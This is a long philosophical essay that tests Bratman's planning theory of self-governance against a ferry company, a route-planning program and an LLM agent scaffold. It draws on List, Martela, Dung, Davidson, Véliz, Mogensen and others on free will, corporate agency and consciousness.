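1. If the agent did not have the intention, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the intention in other, similar circumstances, it would still perform the action.

List gives the example of voting in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, he would not have raised his arm, and with that intention he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of firing in his brain is too specific to be the difference-maker, because with a slightly different pattern he would have had the same intention and still raised his arm.

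Suppose the ferry company's board decides by eight votes to one to open a second route. If the company had not intended to open the route, it would not exist. If the company had had the same intention under another chairman or in different weather, it would still have opened the route. No single director's opinion was necessary, since the motion would have carried with seven votes. A board that votes on the premises separately can even commit a firm to a conclusion that none of its directors accepts. If the vote had been five to four, each of the five directors in favour would have made the difference. But List thinks the company's intention would have made the difference too, because causes at both levels can do so at once.

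### The conditions applied to AI

List wants to establish what we should look for when asking whether an AI system has free will, and he does not claim that any present system has it. One doubt is whether a language model has beliefs, because it may answer the same question differently for different users. Following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he replies that accurate internal representations would help a model predict text, so training could produce them, and that whether it has is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates.

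In List's view, free will, if there is any, belongs to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. This fits with counting the model, its files and the program that calls it together as the agent scaffold. List also doesn't think that waiting for a prompt, as many systems do, rules out agency, since an animal in hibernation does nothing for months and we still count it as an agent when it wakes.

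Suppose the scaffold's plan for moving the firm's accounts includes a step to ask the owner before deleting old records. A programmer can test both counterfactuals directly. She removes the step and runs the agent again to see whether it deletes records without asking. She then restores the step and varies the file names, the date and the wording of the error messages. If the agent still asks, the stored intention controls what it does. The intention has little control if a synonym in an error message makes the agent delete the records. Nobody can rerun a company or a person in this way, so the machine is easier to judge in this respect.

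Simple programs might also meet the criteria. A chess computer considers its legal moves and takes the one with the highest score, which looks like a choice. List attributes free will only where treating something as a chooser is clearly the better explanation, and he withholds it from the chess computer because we can explain it equally well as a device that moves from one board position to the next by a fixed rule. His test would probably also exclude the van program, whose programmers can explain any route from the search procedure and the points. But he allows that if the simpler description of the chess computer has to mention its scoring function, that description may not have eliminated the choices.

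This makes the verdict depend on how hard a system is to explain. Suppose the programmers replace their short scoring table with ten thousand lines of muddled code that produces the same routes. Nobody can follow the code, and the easiest way to predict the vans is to say that the program wants the parcels delivered by six. Surely it hasn't gained free will. List can reply that, unlike Dennett, he treats a good intentional explanation as *evidence* of agency, and evidence can mislead. But then he has to say what it is evidence of. On his definition, a desire can be just an assignment of utility to outcomes, which the van program already had before its code was replaced.

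An agent can also have free will in List's sense without governing itself. Ruth fails to govern herself when she tells her second lie, which goes against her policy. Yet the lie meets List's three conditions, because it is intentional, she could have refrained from it, and her intention makes the difference to whether she tells it. List says that people who act from compulsion fail his conditions, but Ruth is under no compulsion. So even if the ferry company meets all three conditions, that is not enough to show that it governs itself.

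A defender can narrow the gap by applying the two counterfactuals to policies. Without its safety rule, the company would have sent the ferry out with a faulty fire door, and with the rule, the ferry stays in port whoever is on duty. That is a good reason to say that the rule directs the company's conduct. The second company fails the test because it drops its rule when money is short. But the van program also passes once its programmer has added the second table, because the vans would cut across private land without the table and keep to the road with it, whatever parcels they are delivering that day.

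### Martela's claim about existing agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, goes further than List. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he argues that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". These agents combine a model with memory, planning and execution units, so they can create goals, break them into concrete plans and refine their tactics in response to feedback.

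ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* reports that he applied List's conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both meet all three conditions. He told The Debrief that we must assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them, and that the approach should apply widely, though he had examined only these two.

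Of the two, only Voyager exists, so the claim about existing agents rests mainly on it. Voyager is a fair precedent for the agent scaffold, since both make and revise plans. But the argument from prediction has a weakness that List's discussion of chess computers revealed. We may need to talk about a system's goals because it has them, or only because its workings are too complicated to follow.

List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own and objects mainly to the label "functional free will", which Martela contrasts with physical free will. List worries that readers will take the functional kind for a lesser one. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it exists at the level of agents, not at the level of physics. Likewise, anyone who rejects premise 4 can't grant the ferry company mere "functional self-governance" and reserve real self-governance for people,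 because on the planning theory functional self-governance is what Ruth has.

### Scores instead of verdicts

It may seem less extravagant to call the ferry company autonomous if autonomy comes in degrees. List thinks that free will may, since one system can have a wider range of options than another, or more control over what it does. Leonard Dung works out a graded view of agency in detail. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes five dimensions, and a system's scores on all five make up its "agency profile". One of them he calls autonomy, but he means the ability to act and learn without outside intervention, so "independence" is a safer word for it here. Dung doesn't discuss the three doubtful cases. His definitions suggest something like this:

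| Dimension | What earns a high score | Ferry company | Van program | Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Choosing actions by estimating their outcomes and the value of those outcomes | High | High | Fairly high |
| Independence | Starting unprompted, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | High | Low; it learns nothing | Middling; it runs between conversations and keeps notes |
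| Efficacy | Changing the physical world without anyone's help | High, if the crews are part of it | Low; drivers do the driving | Low; it changes files while a user supervises |
| Planning | Making long plans from learned knowledge of means and ends | High | None | Middling |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or reject them | High, if the directors' reflection is the company's | None | Disputed |

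The scripted planner scores zero for planning because Dung counts only learned knowledge of which steps lead to which results, and programmers supplied this program's knowledge. On his account, one system has more agency than another outright only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The van program certainly does worse than the scaffold on planning but may do better on goal-directedness, in which case neither has more agency outright.

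If autonomy comes in degrees, the appeal to judgements about cases loses much of its force. People who deny that the van program is autonomous may be responding to how little autonomy it has, rather than to a complete lack of it. A defender can say that the program governs itself hardly at all, the scaffold somewhat more, and the ferry company to a considerable degree, without having to claim that any of them is as autonomous as Ruth.

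But even agency still has one threshold. Dung holds that anything without minimal goal-directedness, such as a table or a pocket calculator, is not an agent, and that a chess program has it. The critic can raise her objection again at the threshold for autonomy and ask why the van program should get any score at all. Some practical decisions also need a yes or a no. A court cannot hold a company 40 per cent responsible for a drowning on the ground that it is 40 per cent autonomous, at least not without an argument that the degree of responsibility should match the degree of autonomy.

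Besides, a profile records what a system can do, which is the wrong thing to measure for Bratman's purposes. Ruth's profile is the same on the day she posts her second lie as on the day she answers the flour merchant honestly, but she governs herself on only one of those days. Similarly, Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency on his efficacy dimension. But a woman in that condition who refuses a treatment because of what she has long cared about may govern herself completely.

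A better scale would measure how far a standpoint directs what the agent does and how coherent that standpoint is. Bratman already allows for degrees of this sort in the case of Sartre's young man. The ferry company would still score well on this scale, and the second company would score badly. But to place the van program on it, we first have to decide whether the program has a standpoint, and the critic's original objection was that it doesn't.

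### The corporate autonomy problem

If firms are moral agents, it seems they must have basic moral rights, such as rights to life and liberty, and hardly anyone believes they do. Rehg (2022), in *Business Firms as Moral Agents*, calls this the "corporate autonomy problem", a label he takes from Frank Hindriks. If the ferry company does govern itself and has a right to life, then shareholders who vote to wind it up and sell the ships have done something close to killing it.

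Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, sets out an argument that some philosophers make against corporate moral agency. If corporations are moral agents, they are persons, and if they are persons, they are entitled to protections traditionally reserved for human beings. These philosophers find that conclusion absurd, so they deny that corporations are moral agents. Sepinwall (2015), in *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs*, describes why people find it hard to accept either position on corporate moral agency: denying it means we cannot blame corporations for their wrongs, while accepting it means we have to recognise their rights.

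The problem concerns moral agents, and a being can govern itself without being one. List makes the same point about free will. He thinks great apes have it, but that we don't hold them responsible because they lack the capacity for moral thought. But a company that weighs expected injuries against profits is a more plausible moral agent than an ape, so this distinction is of limited use to the defender.

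Hess answers that even highly sophisticated moral agency does not make a corporation a person of the kind that has those rights. List and Pettit similarly call group agents moral agents but not moral patients, meaning that they lack moral standing. List connects this with their lack of phenomenal consciousness, so consciousness matters in his account of what we owe to whom, though not in his account of free will. In *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, Schwartzman and Walt (2017) separate agency from moral status more completely, arguing that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status and that only a moral theory can determine who has rights. This is especially damaging to any attempt to derive rights from List's argument about explanation. Even if economists cannot explain the ferry trade without mentioning the company, that does not determine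 whether its shareholders may dissolve it.

The separation is much harder for followers of Kant, who base moral status on rational nature rather than the ability to feel pain. Hess herself makes it harder still by arguing, in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), that firms without consciousness can satisfy increasingly demanding accounts of Kantian moral agency. One of these accounts requires an agent to give itself universalisable principles and treat its own "humanity" as an end. If a firm can do that, a Kantian needs a special reason to deny that it is an end in itself.

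Rehg argues that firms are derivative agents. Cooperating people form them for particular purposes, so they are not ends in themselves. He borrows Stephen Darwall's distinction between respect, which we owe to persons as such, and esteem, which we give to merit. We can esteem a morally autonomous firm as an achievement of its members, as we might admire an orchestra, but no one wrongs the firm when its members disband.

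Something created for a purpose can still be an end in itself, as a child would be even if her parents had her to provide an heir for the farm. The more persuasive part of Rehg's reply is that a firm consists of people, so every member who had a claim to respect still has it after the ferry company dissolves.

That reply doesn't help with the agent scaffold, which has no members. Rehg briefly considers a self-driving vehicle trained to make reliably moral choices. He denies that we should esteem it, because a machine without general intelligence, like a tool, cannot receive esteem. This reason weakens as machines become more general. Dung reports that several philosophers are sympathetic to the view that some form of agency is enough for moral status, even without consciousness. One suggestion is that a being's interests begin to matter when it can reflect on them and endorse them. Someone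 who holds that view and thinks the scaffold governs itself has to ask whether its owner may delete it in July, once the accounts have moved.

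## The view that plans can give a system intentions without self-governance

A defender of the planning theory can avoid that question by conceding only that the ferry company, and perhaps the scaffold, makes plans and carries them out. She can say that neither has a standpoint, so neither governs itself. In saying this, she rejects premise 3 of the critic's argument. People can also have intentions without governing themselves, as when Ruth intends to post her second lie but does not govern herself in posting it. But Ruth has a standpoint, and the lie conflicts with it, so the defender still needs to explain how something could have intentions and no standpoint at all.

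In *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Bratman (2022) argues that organised institutions, such as companies and universities, have intentions of their own and act on them, although they are not rational subjects in the way people are. The further claim that such institutions do not govern themselves extends his view about intention, and the defender has to argue for it separately.

### Building a company's intention out of people's plans

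Some philosophers describe institutions using only the plans that people make alone or in small groups. Others attribute plans to the institution itself, without building them out of anyone's plans. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, places Bratman between the two. Bratman thinks that institutions really have intentions, but he wants to construct these from individuals' plans.

His example is Medic Supply, a company that intends to send medical supplies to a certain country. Suppose Ana and Ben sit on the committee that decides on shipments. The construction starts with individual plans, such as Ana's plan to read the week's requests on Monday. The next step is shared intention, as with the two people opening a bakery. Ana and Ben each intend that the two of them review the requests, and their intentions interlock. They don't need the same motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia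 of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out, members of rival parties can pass a law together even when each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. A shared policy is more general, since each intends that they handle requests this way whenever requests arrive.

Shared policies alone can't hold a large company together. Most employees have never met one another, staff come and go, and some don't care what the company achieves. In a review of Kirk Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman discusses Scott Shapiro's example of a judge who does her job only for the pay. She doesn't intend for the legal system to function, but she is still one of its officials.

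Bratman therefore turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. On Hart's account, a group has a social rule when its members regularly behave in a certain way and at least some of them treat this behaviour as a standard, criticising themselves and others for departing from it. Bratman explains this treatment of the behaviour as a standard in terms of a shared policy of conforming. Only a core of people, the "kernel", need to share the policy. Those in the "penumbra" comply because of what the kernel does, and may do so because they fear a penalty, for example, or find it convenient to do what everyone else does.

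Social rules of procedure are rules about how to settle questions, and they can give some people authority over others. Suppose a shipment at Medic Supply goes ahead if most of the committee approves it. When the committee votes for a shipment, its decision is an output of this rule. As Brown explains, Bratman sets three conditions that an output must meet to count as the institution's. It must be consistent with the institution's other outputs, unless an authorised rule for settling conflicts licenses it. It must tend to shape later thought and action. Disagreement among members about means or relevant facts must also be limited, unless something compensates for it.

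The vote now does for Medic Supply what Ruth's January decision did for her. Warehouse staff look for a cargo flight, and a buyer turns down an order that would use up the same stock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, Bratman relies on a functional theory of intention. On this theory, the result of the vote is an intention because it functions as one, and it belongs to Medic Supply.

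### Sending supplies for no reason

Medic Supply's employees support the shipment for different reasons. One wants to reduce suffering, another wants to keep promises to donors, a third thinks the law requires it, and a fourth wants to support the local government. Such reasons can be incompatible, since someone else could vote for the shipment in the hope of making people less dependent on that government. The company need not adopt any of these reasons. Bratman concludes that it can intend to send the supplies without having a reason of its own.

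This conflicts with an influential view of Donald Davidson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that he thought we make sense of an action by placing it in a wider system of the agent's attitudes. You flip a switch because you want light and believe that the switch will turn it on. But nobody could have only that desire and that belief. In the essays collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson holds that a state counts as an attitude only within a dense web of other attitudes, a claim philosophers call holism about the mental.

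Davidson argues that to play chess, a computer would have to want to win or at least understand what winning is. This takes a general idea of winning at anything and some grasp of rules and games. An ordinary desire to win also competes with other things you value, and it fades if you keep losing. In another of his examples, a computer reports that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson denies that it knows this, because it has no idea what flights and weekdays are or where Turin is. He thinks that until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, we can say that goals and facts are *represented* in it but not that it has those goals or knows those facts.

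A company's attitudes seem far too sparse to meet this standard. Ludwig thinks the mind of a committee can be empty "except for a handful of thoughts". Bratman reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. An individual is an intentional agent only if she has a dense web of attitudes.
2. The same holds for every agent.
3. Institutions have no such web.
4. So there are no institutional agents, and what we describe as an institution's actions are the actions of people.

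List and Pettit accept the first two steps and argue that some groups are exceptions to the third. Bratman doubts the second. He suggests that the agency of individuals is only one species of intentional agency, so other intentional agents may not need everything that individuals need. He only raises this possibility in the review, but he defends it in the 2022 book. Bratman (2023), in a talk also called *Shared and Institutional Agency*, describes the result as supporting adjustments to Davidson's views of mind, intention and agency.

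### Whether function is enough outside a mind

In his 2023 review of *Shared and Institutional Agency*, Abraham Roth questions the inference from function to intention. Function may be enough to distinguish an intention from a desire within one person's mind, but it doesn't follow that anything with a similar function in a community is an intention. Similarly, we can tell a knight from a bishop on a chessboard by how it moves, but a commuter who takes two steps forward and one to the side is not a knight. Roth also says a state arguably counts as an intention only against a rich background of other mental states, and Medic Supply seems to have hardly any.

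Bratman replies that there is a rich background, but it is distributed among the participants. This is a good answer to one of Davidson's worries. Medic Supply's plan to ship on Tuesday can be about Tuesday because its employees know what Tuesday is, even if the company has no further beliefs about the days of the week. But as Roth points out, a person's other attitudes also supply the reason that makes sense of her intention, and the employees' attitudes may not together supply a coherent reason for the shipment. Bratman accepts this as a fact about institutions that a theory of intention should allow for.

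### Brown on evidence and reasons

Brown thinks Bratman must allow that institutions have reasons, because we judge agents by their reasons. Suppose two companies adopt the same green policy, one to help the environment and the other to attract customers who care about it. Only the first deserves praise for helping the environment.

Bratman does allow an institution to have further aims. Medic Supply's procedure might produce the fuller output "send supplies in order to relieve suffering", and the company's activity would then have to respond to that aim, which he calls "induced teleology". Brown argues that induced teleology is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting for a reason. It is not necessary because a company that has often accepted lower returns for the sake of the environment may adopt a green policy for the same reason, even if no official decision mentions it. It is not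 sufficient because an oil company that cares only about profit may officially resolve to reduce its activity in a river delta in order to protect the birds, and may even make sure that the birds benefit if green investors are checking.

Bratman would face problems if he tried to derive an institution's reasons from those of its members. If the institution acts for a reason only when enough members share it, any threshold, such as 70 per cent, seems arbitrary. A threshold also gives the wrong result in an example that Brown takes from Jennifer Lackey. Sixty museum guards all conclude that one of the guards is planning a theft. Twenty have good grounds to suspect Albert, twenty to suspect Bernard and twenty to suspect Cecil. The group's belief seems justified, although no single reason for it is common to most of the guards. If we instead count every member's reasons as the institution's,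 its reasons can contradict one another.

Belief raises a similar problem. An oil company might accept a claim about the climate as a basis for its plans because the claim suits its profits. Bratman counts this acceptance as a belief only if it is closely tied to the evidence, so he needs an account of what an institution's evidence is. Brown argues that it can't be whatever the company's procedures admit, since they might exclude solid research and let in fringe views. It also can't be everything that any member knows, since if a man in a university department harasses a colleague and neither reports it, the department may have no evidence of the harassment, however good its complaints system is.

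Brown concludes that we should explore attributing attitudes directly to institutions. Doing so would make the defender's position harder to maintain. A company that repeatedly gives up profit for the environment for its own reasons appears to have a settled view of what matters. Acting for a reason is not enough for self-governance, since Ruth also posts her second lie for a reason. But the more reasons of its own a company has, the less plausible it is that the company has no standpoint.

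### From no reason to no standpoint

If Bratman is right about Medic Supply, the defender can extend Bratman's account to self-governance. On that account, policies about what to treat as a reason are central to an agent's standpoint. Medic Supply has decided to send the supplies without deciding what counts in favour of sending them. If next year the company has to choose between relieving more suffering and keeping a promise to a donor, its plan doesn't indicate which matters more to it. So the company can have an intention without a standpoint on the matter.

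But Medic Supply could take a stand, and the ferry company already has. Its board decided that no saving counts in favour of sailing with a known defect. This rule is the output of a procedure, and it functions as a self-governing policy. If an output that functions as an intention is an intention, an output that functions as a self-governing policy should be a self-governing policy. Hindriks (2023) proposes in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* that even if institutions can act for literally no reason, a morally accountable one will avoid doing so. A company that avoided it would have reasons of its own, and the defender could no longer point to their absence.

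The critic can also use Bratman's account of how institutions persist, which Roth describes as Lockean. Ruth's policies have authority to speak for her partly because they help make her one person over time. The ferry company's rules seem to help make it one company in the same way. Roth gives the defender a partial reply. Shared agency, as Bratman understands it, doesn't allow for a change of participants, so a new generation may be coping with its predecessors' institution rather than taking part in it. A new board that carries on the old board's fleet plan may therefore lack the links between earlier and later intentions that Bratman's four-part model requires. But this reply doesn't help the defender if the same nine directors serve for all five years of the plan.

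### Restricting the theory to beings with a full psychology

Another reply, which doesn't require examining what each company has voted for, is that Bratman offered his conditions for self-governance only for beings that already have a full human-like psychology. His writing gives this some support. He opens his essay on self-governance over time by focusing the question on us, as planning agents whose intentional activity nearly all belongs to larger plans. But asking a question about people doesn't confine the answer to them, so this restriction is also an extension of his view.

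The restriction isn't ad hoc, because the defender has a better reason for it than that it removes the counterexamples. What a policy does depends on what surrounds it. Ruth's policy about revenge affects what she tells the flour merchant, which stories she repeats to her sister, and how she responds to news that her old partner is ill. The van program's second table only cancels a bonus for shortcuts. So the defender can identify a functional difference between Ruth's policy and the table. This also fits Roth's suggestion that function may identify a mental state only within a mind.

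However, Bratman denies that intention requires a dense web of attitudes. If such a web belongs to only one species of intentional agency, it might also belong to only one species of self-governance. The defender's best answer is that an intention only has to settle what to do, whereas a standpoint has to include what counts for and against doing it. That is a good reason to require attitudes about the matter being decided, but not a full human psychology. The ferry company needs attitudes about defects, injuries and money to follow its safety rule, but it is hard to see why it would need any about music or friendship.

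The restriction also achieves less than the defender may want. A chart of doses for adults does not imply that the drug has no effect on children. Similarly, if Bratman's conditions apply only to beings with a full psychology, the defender can reject premise 2, but the theory then implies neither that the ferry company governs itself nor that it doesn't.

To reach a verdict, the defender has to make a full psychology *necessary* for self-governance. She could say that this adds nothing to the theory, because nothing counts as a policy without such a background. But requiring that psychology to be "human-like" would be too restrictive. An alien that never felt envy or boredom might still direct its life by its own policies, and excluding it would be chauvinism in Block's sense. The defender should instead require many interconnected attitudes, whether or not they resemble ours.

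### The three cases under the restriction

Even this version does not easily settle the case of the ferry company, because Hess credits companies with many attitudes, while Ludwig credits them with very few. Davidson, like Block, would not rule the company out for being made of people, since he says his view of us would not change if we turned out to be made of tiny intelligent creatures.

The van program fails about as clearly as Davidson's chess computer. It deducts points for late parcels without knowing what a parcel is or what being late for anything else would mean. It probably lacks even the thinner kind of intention that Bratman attributes to institutions, because Medic Supply's few attitudes depend on its members' minds and the program has no members. There are people around the program, including the managers who have agreed to use its routes, but if their attitudes supply the background,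 the day's route plan is an output of the delivery firm's procedures, and the intention to follow it is the firm's. The program is then part of how the firm decides, like the voting slips at Medic Supply.

The agent scaffold is much harder to exclude. Davidson was writing in 1990 about the computers he knew, and he objected that being good at a single task was not enough. The scaffold's language model can explain what a flight is, describe where Turin is and work out which day follows Tuesday. It can also explain invoices, tax years and apologies. The scaffold therefore has a far broader range of supporting information than the van program, and Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think.

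He also held that a creature can think about squid only if the thought traces back causally to squid, and that an artefact must have learned from its own causal interactions with the world. A model that learned about squid from text is connected to them only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. The scaffold has closer contact with its work, since it opens the firm's ledgers, finds that the new software rejects a file, and records what went wrong. Bogdanović, in *Holistic and conceptual character of the mental in Donald Davidson's work*, points to a further requirement, that a creature must be able to have the thought that it may be wrong. A note in the scaffold's files that it had misread the date format looks like such a thought. A defender can still ask whether the words mean anything to the system that wrote them.

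The scaffold has a weaker claim to desires. Ruth's wish to run a bakery competes with her wishes for sleep, money and time with her sister. The scaffold has its plan for June, its rule about accuracy and speed, and whatever tendencies the model acquired in training, such as flattery. After the software has rejected ten files, the scaffold might recommend giving up. The defender can say that it has only revised an estimate, not grown tired of the task. If growing tired is just a change in how an agent weighs its options and what it then does, a programmer could test for it and might find it. If growing tired also has to feel like something, a lack of feeling would rule the scaffold out, however many connected attitudes it had.

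## The view that autonomy needs a conscious subject

A defender of the planning theory could make conscious experience the requirement for autonomy if a lack of feeling would rule the scaffold out however many attitudes it had. On this view, the ferry company, the van program and the scaffold do not govern themselves because none of them has conscious experience.

Many people seem to think something similar about free will. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall ask us to imagine humanoid robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In a passage that the blog Ethical Psychology (2019) reprints, they report that people seem to treat the capacity for conscious emotion as essential to free will, and suggest that people expect a free agent to feel the emotions involved in genuinely caring about its choices and their outcomes.

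Ruth has free will even when she fails to govern herself, so these judgements are weak evidence about autonomy without an argument. Philosophers offer two arguments, which are easy to confuse. One concerns what it takes to care about anything, and the other concerns what it takes for a policy to belong to someone.

### Caring as something felt

Ruth adopted her policy against revenge because she cared more about the life she was building than about ruining her old partner. Without the caring, it seems, the weights in her policy would be mere numbers. The argument from caring runs:

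1. An agent governs itself only if it cares how things go.
2. Caring is partly a matter of feeling, such as dreading one outcome and being glad of another.
3. Nothing can feel anything without phenomenal consciousness.
4. So nothing can govern itself without phenomenal consciousness.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms are not autonomous. Self-governing agents reflect on their values, endorse them and act on them, and she holds that what cannot feel cannot value. Suppose a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. For the robot, she says, the person's struggle is only an instruction and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list with numbers for their importance, which is a fair description of the van program's table.

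The last part of Bratman's planning model requires Ruth to have her own self-governance as an end and to care about it for its own sake. If caring has to be felt, the model already requires consciousness.

Part of Véliz's case is out of date. She says that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it. But the scaffold's user can tell it that a tax inspector may ask for the old records, and it may then keep them without anyone changing its program. Véliz could reply that the inspection still doesn't matter to the scaffold, but then her argument rests on feeling alone. She also requires more than phenomenal consciousness. By sentience she means the capacity to experience pleasure and pain, and she allows that a being might have experiences without either. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds, but found nothing pleasant or painful, would be conscious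 and still fail her test.

### Artemis and the radio man

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, denies that autonomy requires emotion. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She decides what to do by rational reflection, and her judgements about what is good or right are reasonably accurate, coherent and effective. She knows enough about the world and her options, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen thinks these conditions are sufficient for autonomy, and none of them mentions emotions, moods or sensations such as pain.

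One might object that Artemis would have no motive to do anything. Mogensen considers the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds off, though he neither enjoys doing so nor sees any good in it. In some sense he wants the radios on, but that doesn't make his behaviour intelligible. Quinn thinks the man lacks the thought that something good will come of it, while Smithies thinks he lacks a disposition to *feel* a desire for it. Mogensen thinks that either the thought or the disposition would make the behaviour intelligible, so Artemis can act intelligibly on her judgements alone.

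The van program is much like the radio man. It moves parcels towards their addresses without enjoying it or thinking that punctuality is good. A defender can therefore explain what is wrong with the van program without mentioning feeling.

Ruth's conduct also supports Mogensen's view. Suppose she repays a cousin she can't stand because she thinks she owes the money, and gets no satisfaction from it. She surely still governs herself. Someone who thinks caring must be felt can answer that Ruth cares about honesty in general and would feel guilty if she kept the money. That may be true of Ruth, but it doesn't explain why Artemis would lack autonomy when she too judges that she ought to repay a debt and repays it.

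Mogensen thinks feeling is necessary for a life to go well or badly for the one living it. He describes a lawyer who sincerely believes that a small town would suit him best, but who is glum whenever he visits. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is wrong about what is good for him, because he feels no attraction to small-town life. It doesn't follow that he would fail to govern himself if he moved there. The argument from caring owes some of its appeal to the assumption that whoever directs a life must have something at stake in it, and Artemis is a reason to doubt that. But Mogensen also acknowledges plausible views on which autonomy does entail phenomenal consciousness, so he shows at most that autonomy doesn't require emotion.

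### Guilt without a pang

Others agree that an agent must care but deny that caring must be felt. Björnsson and Hess begin with what guilt does. A person who feels guilty believes she is to blame and keeps her attention on it. She accepts rebuke, compensates her victim and changes her behavior, and she does some of this without calculating what she will gain.

Björnsson and Hess then imagine a chemical company, Acme, whose competitor accuses it of polluting a river. After a quick investigation, Acme's board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, donates to environmental causes and starts preparing an expensive clean-up. Its staff may privately think the accusation is false. Acme may be paying because its settled position is that one pays for the harm one does, not because it wants to protect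 its image. When a fuller investigation shows that the competitor polluted the river, Acme withdraws its apologies and publicly blames the competitor, which Björnsson and Hess consider the equivalent of indignation.

Guilt is painful for a person, and her victims may think it should be. Björnsson and Hess answer that guilt also disrupts a company such as Acme, whose new values conflict with its old habits and commitments, giving it a motive to end the conflict. They treat caring similarly, as a matter of whether an agent can recognise what is morally relevant, respond to it without an ulterior motive, and examine its priorities when it has responded badly. They see nothing that a feeling would add, and they challenge sceptics to identify something.

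One could say that guilt without pain isn't guilt, but Björnsson and Hess's challenge is harder to meet for self-governance. Caring belongs in an account of self-governance because it keeps Ruth to her policy when she could break it unnoticed, and an unfelt state could do that too. However, Björnsson and Hess admit that their conclusion is conditional: if companies have equivalents of beliefs and desires, they can have equivalents of guilt. Someone who finds corporate guilt absurd can instead conclude that companies don't have equivalents of beliefs.

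In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* Hess makes a similar point about autonomy in Kant's sense, which means giving oneself the moral law. Suppose the ferry company's directors ask what would happen if every operator sailed with hidden defects. They see that nobody would trust a ferry again, so they adopt the safety rule as one that all operators could follow. The rule then guides what the company does, and no warm feeling about duty is needed. A Kantian might object that the directors did all the reasoning, and that the company is not a further self that gave itself a law. That objection would stand even if caring needed no feeling.

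### Policies that belong to nobody

Imagine a being that sees, hears and thinks, but that nothing ever pleases or upsets. The argument from caring excludes it. The argument from the missing subject doesn't, because there is still someone there to have a view:

1. A standpoint is where someone stands.
2. There is someone only if there is, or could be, something it is like to be that individual.
3. There is nothing it is like, and could be nothing it is like, to be the ferry company, the van program or the scaffold.
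4. So their policies express nobody's standpoint, except perhaps that of the people who wrote them.

The argument includes the words "could be" because Ruth keeps her policies through dreamless sleep. It doesn't reintroduce the little person in her head, since the only subject it requires is Ruth. When the flour merchant asks about her old partner, the same person feels tempted to take revenge and declines to do so. The finance director may feel tempted by a saving that the ferry company disregards, and the managers may be the ones who decline to pursue it, but nobody else is involved.

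Bratman's own defence of policies gives this argument some support. He holds that Ruth's policies represent where she stands partly because they help make her one person over time, as her memories do. The ferry company has minutes recording what the board decided in January, but the company itself does not remember what January was like.

Leffler's *Zombies Incorporated* makes a similar argument. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Leffler thinks companies resemble zombies because they have states that work like beliefs and desires but no experiences. On this view, a mental state must be one that its owner could experience. Some of an agent's mental states may be unconscious, but the agent can't be permanently unable to experience any of them. Companies therefore have no mental states and only mimic agents like us.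 If a policy is a mental state, then the ferry company has no policies.

Leffler supports this with judgements about how we may treat companies. It seems acceptable to shut down or break up an energy company that pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but it would be outrageous to kill or maim a motorist who did the same. Leffler concludes that companies are not "standard agents", meaning agents with the same kind of psychology as human beings, and that the best explanation is their lack of conscious experience. He allows that companies may have some moral standing. They may be "notable", as an ancient tree or a pyramid may be, which leaves us free to let our own interests decide how we treat them. He denies that they are "respectable", because their standing doesn't constrain what we do to them in pursuit of those interests.

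We can learn little about self-governance from these judgements. We may be free to close the energy company because it has no welfare to lose, whether or not it has a standpoint. The claim about mental states is more relevant, but imagining zombies doesn't establish it. If zombies are possible, a state can do what a policy does without any experience. It doesn't follow that zombies have no policies. It is easier to accept that they have no toothaches, which consist largely in how they feel, than that they have no plans. Ruth's plan for the bakery shaped her choices for months, including many that she made without thinking of it. A functionalist can also reject the second premise by saying that the one who has a standpoint is just whatever the plans and policies hold together.

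### How integrated a company is

The third premise also needs support. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defends it for companies. He distinguishes experience from awareness, which is functional and which he thinks groups have. His university, for example, closes for the holidays and "wakes up" only in an emergency, such as a scandal in the press. To find out whether there is also something it is like to be the university, we need a principle that connects how a system works with whether it has experience.

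Many candidate criteria for consciousness give bad results. If agency were enough, thermostats might be conscious, and if consciousness required thoughts about one's own thoughts, many animals would probably lack it. List prefers a principle from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. On this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another, as measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

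List explains Φ using a simplified version by Scott Aaronson, who does not accept the theory. Think of a system as a set of switches with a rule that fixes their next states. Divide them into two groups, A and B. Keep A's present state fixed, set B's switches at random, and measure how uncertain A's next state becomes, averaging over A's possible states. This quantity, EI(B→A), shows how much A depends on B. EI(A→B) shows the reverse. Then:

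Φ = EI(B→A) + EI(A→B), for the division where the system comes apart most easily.

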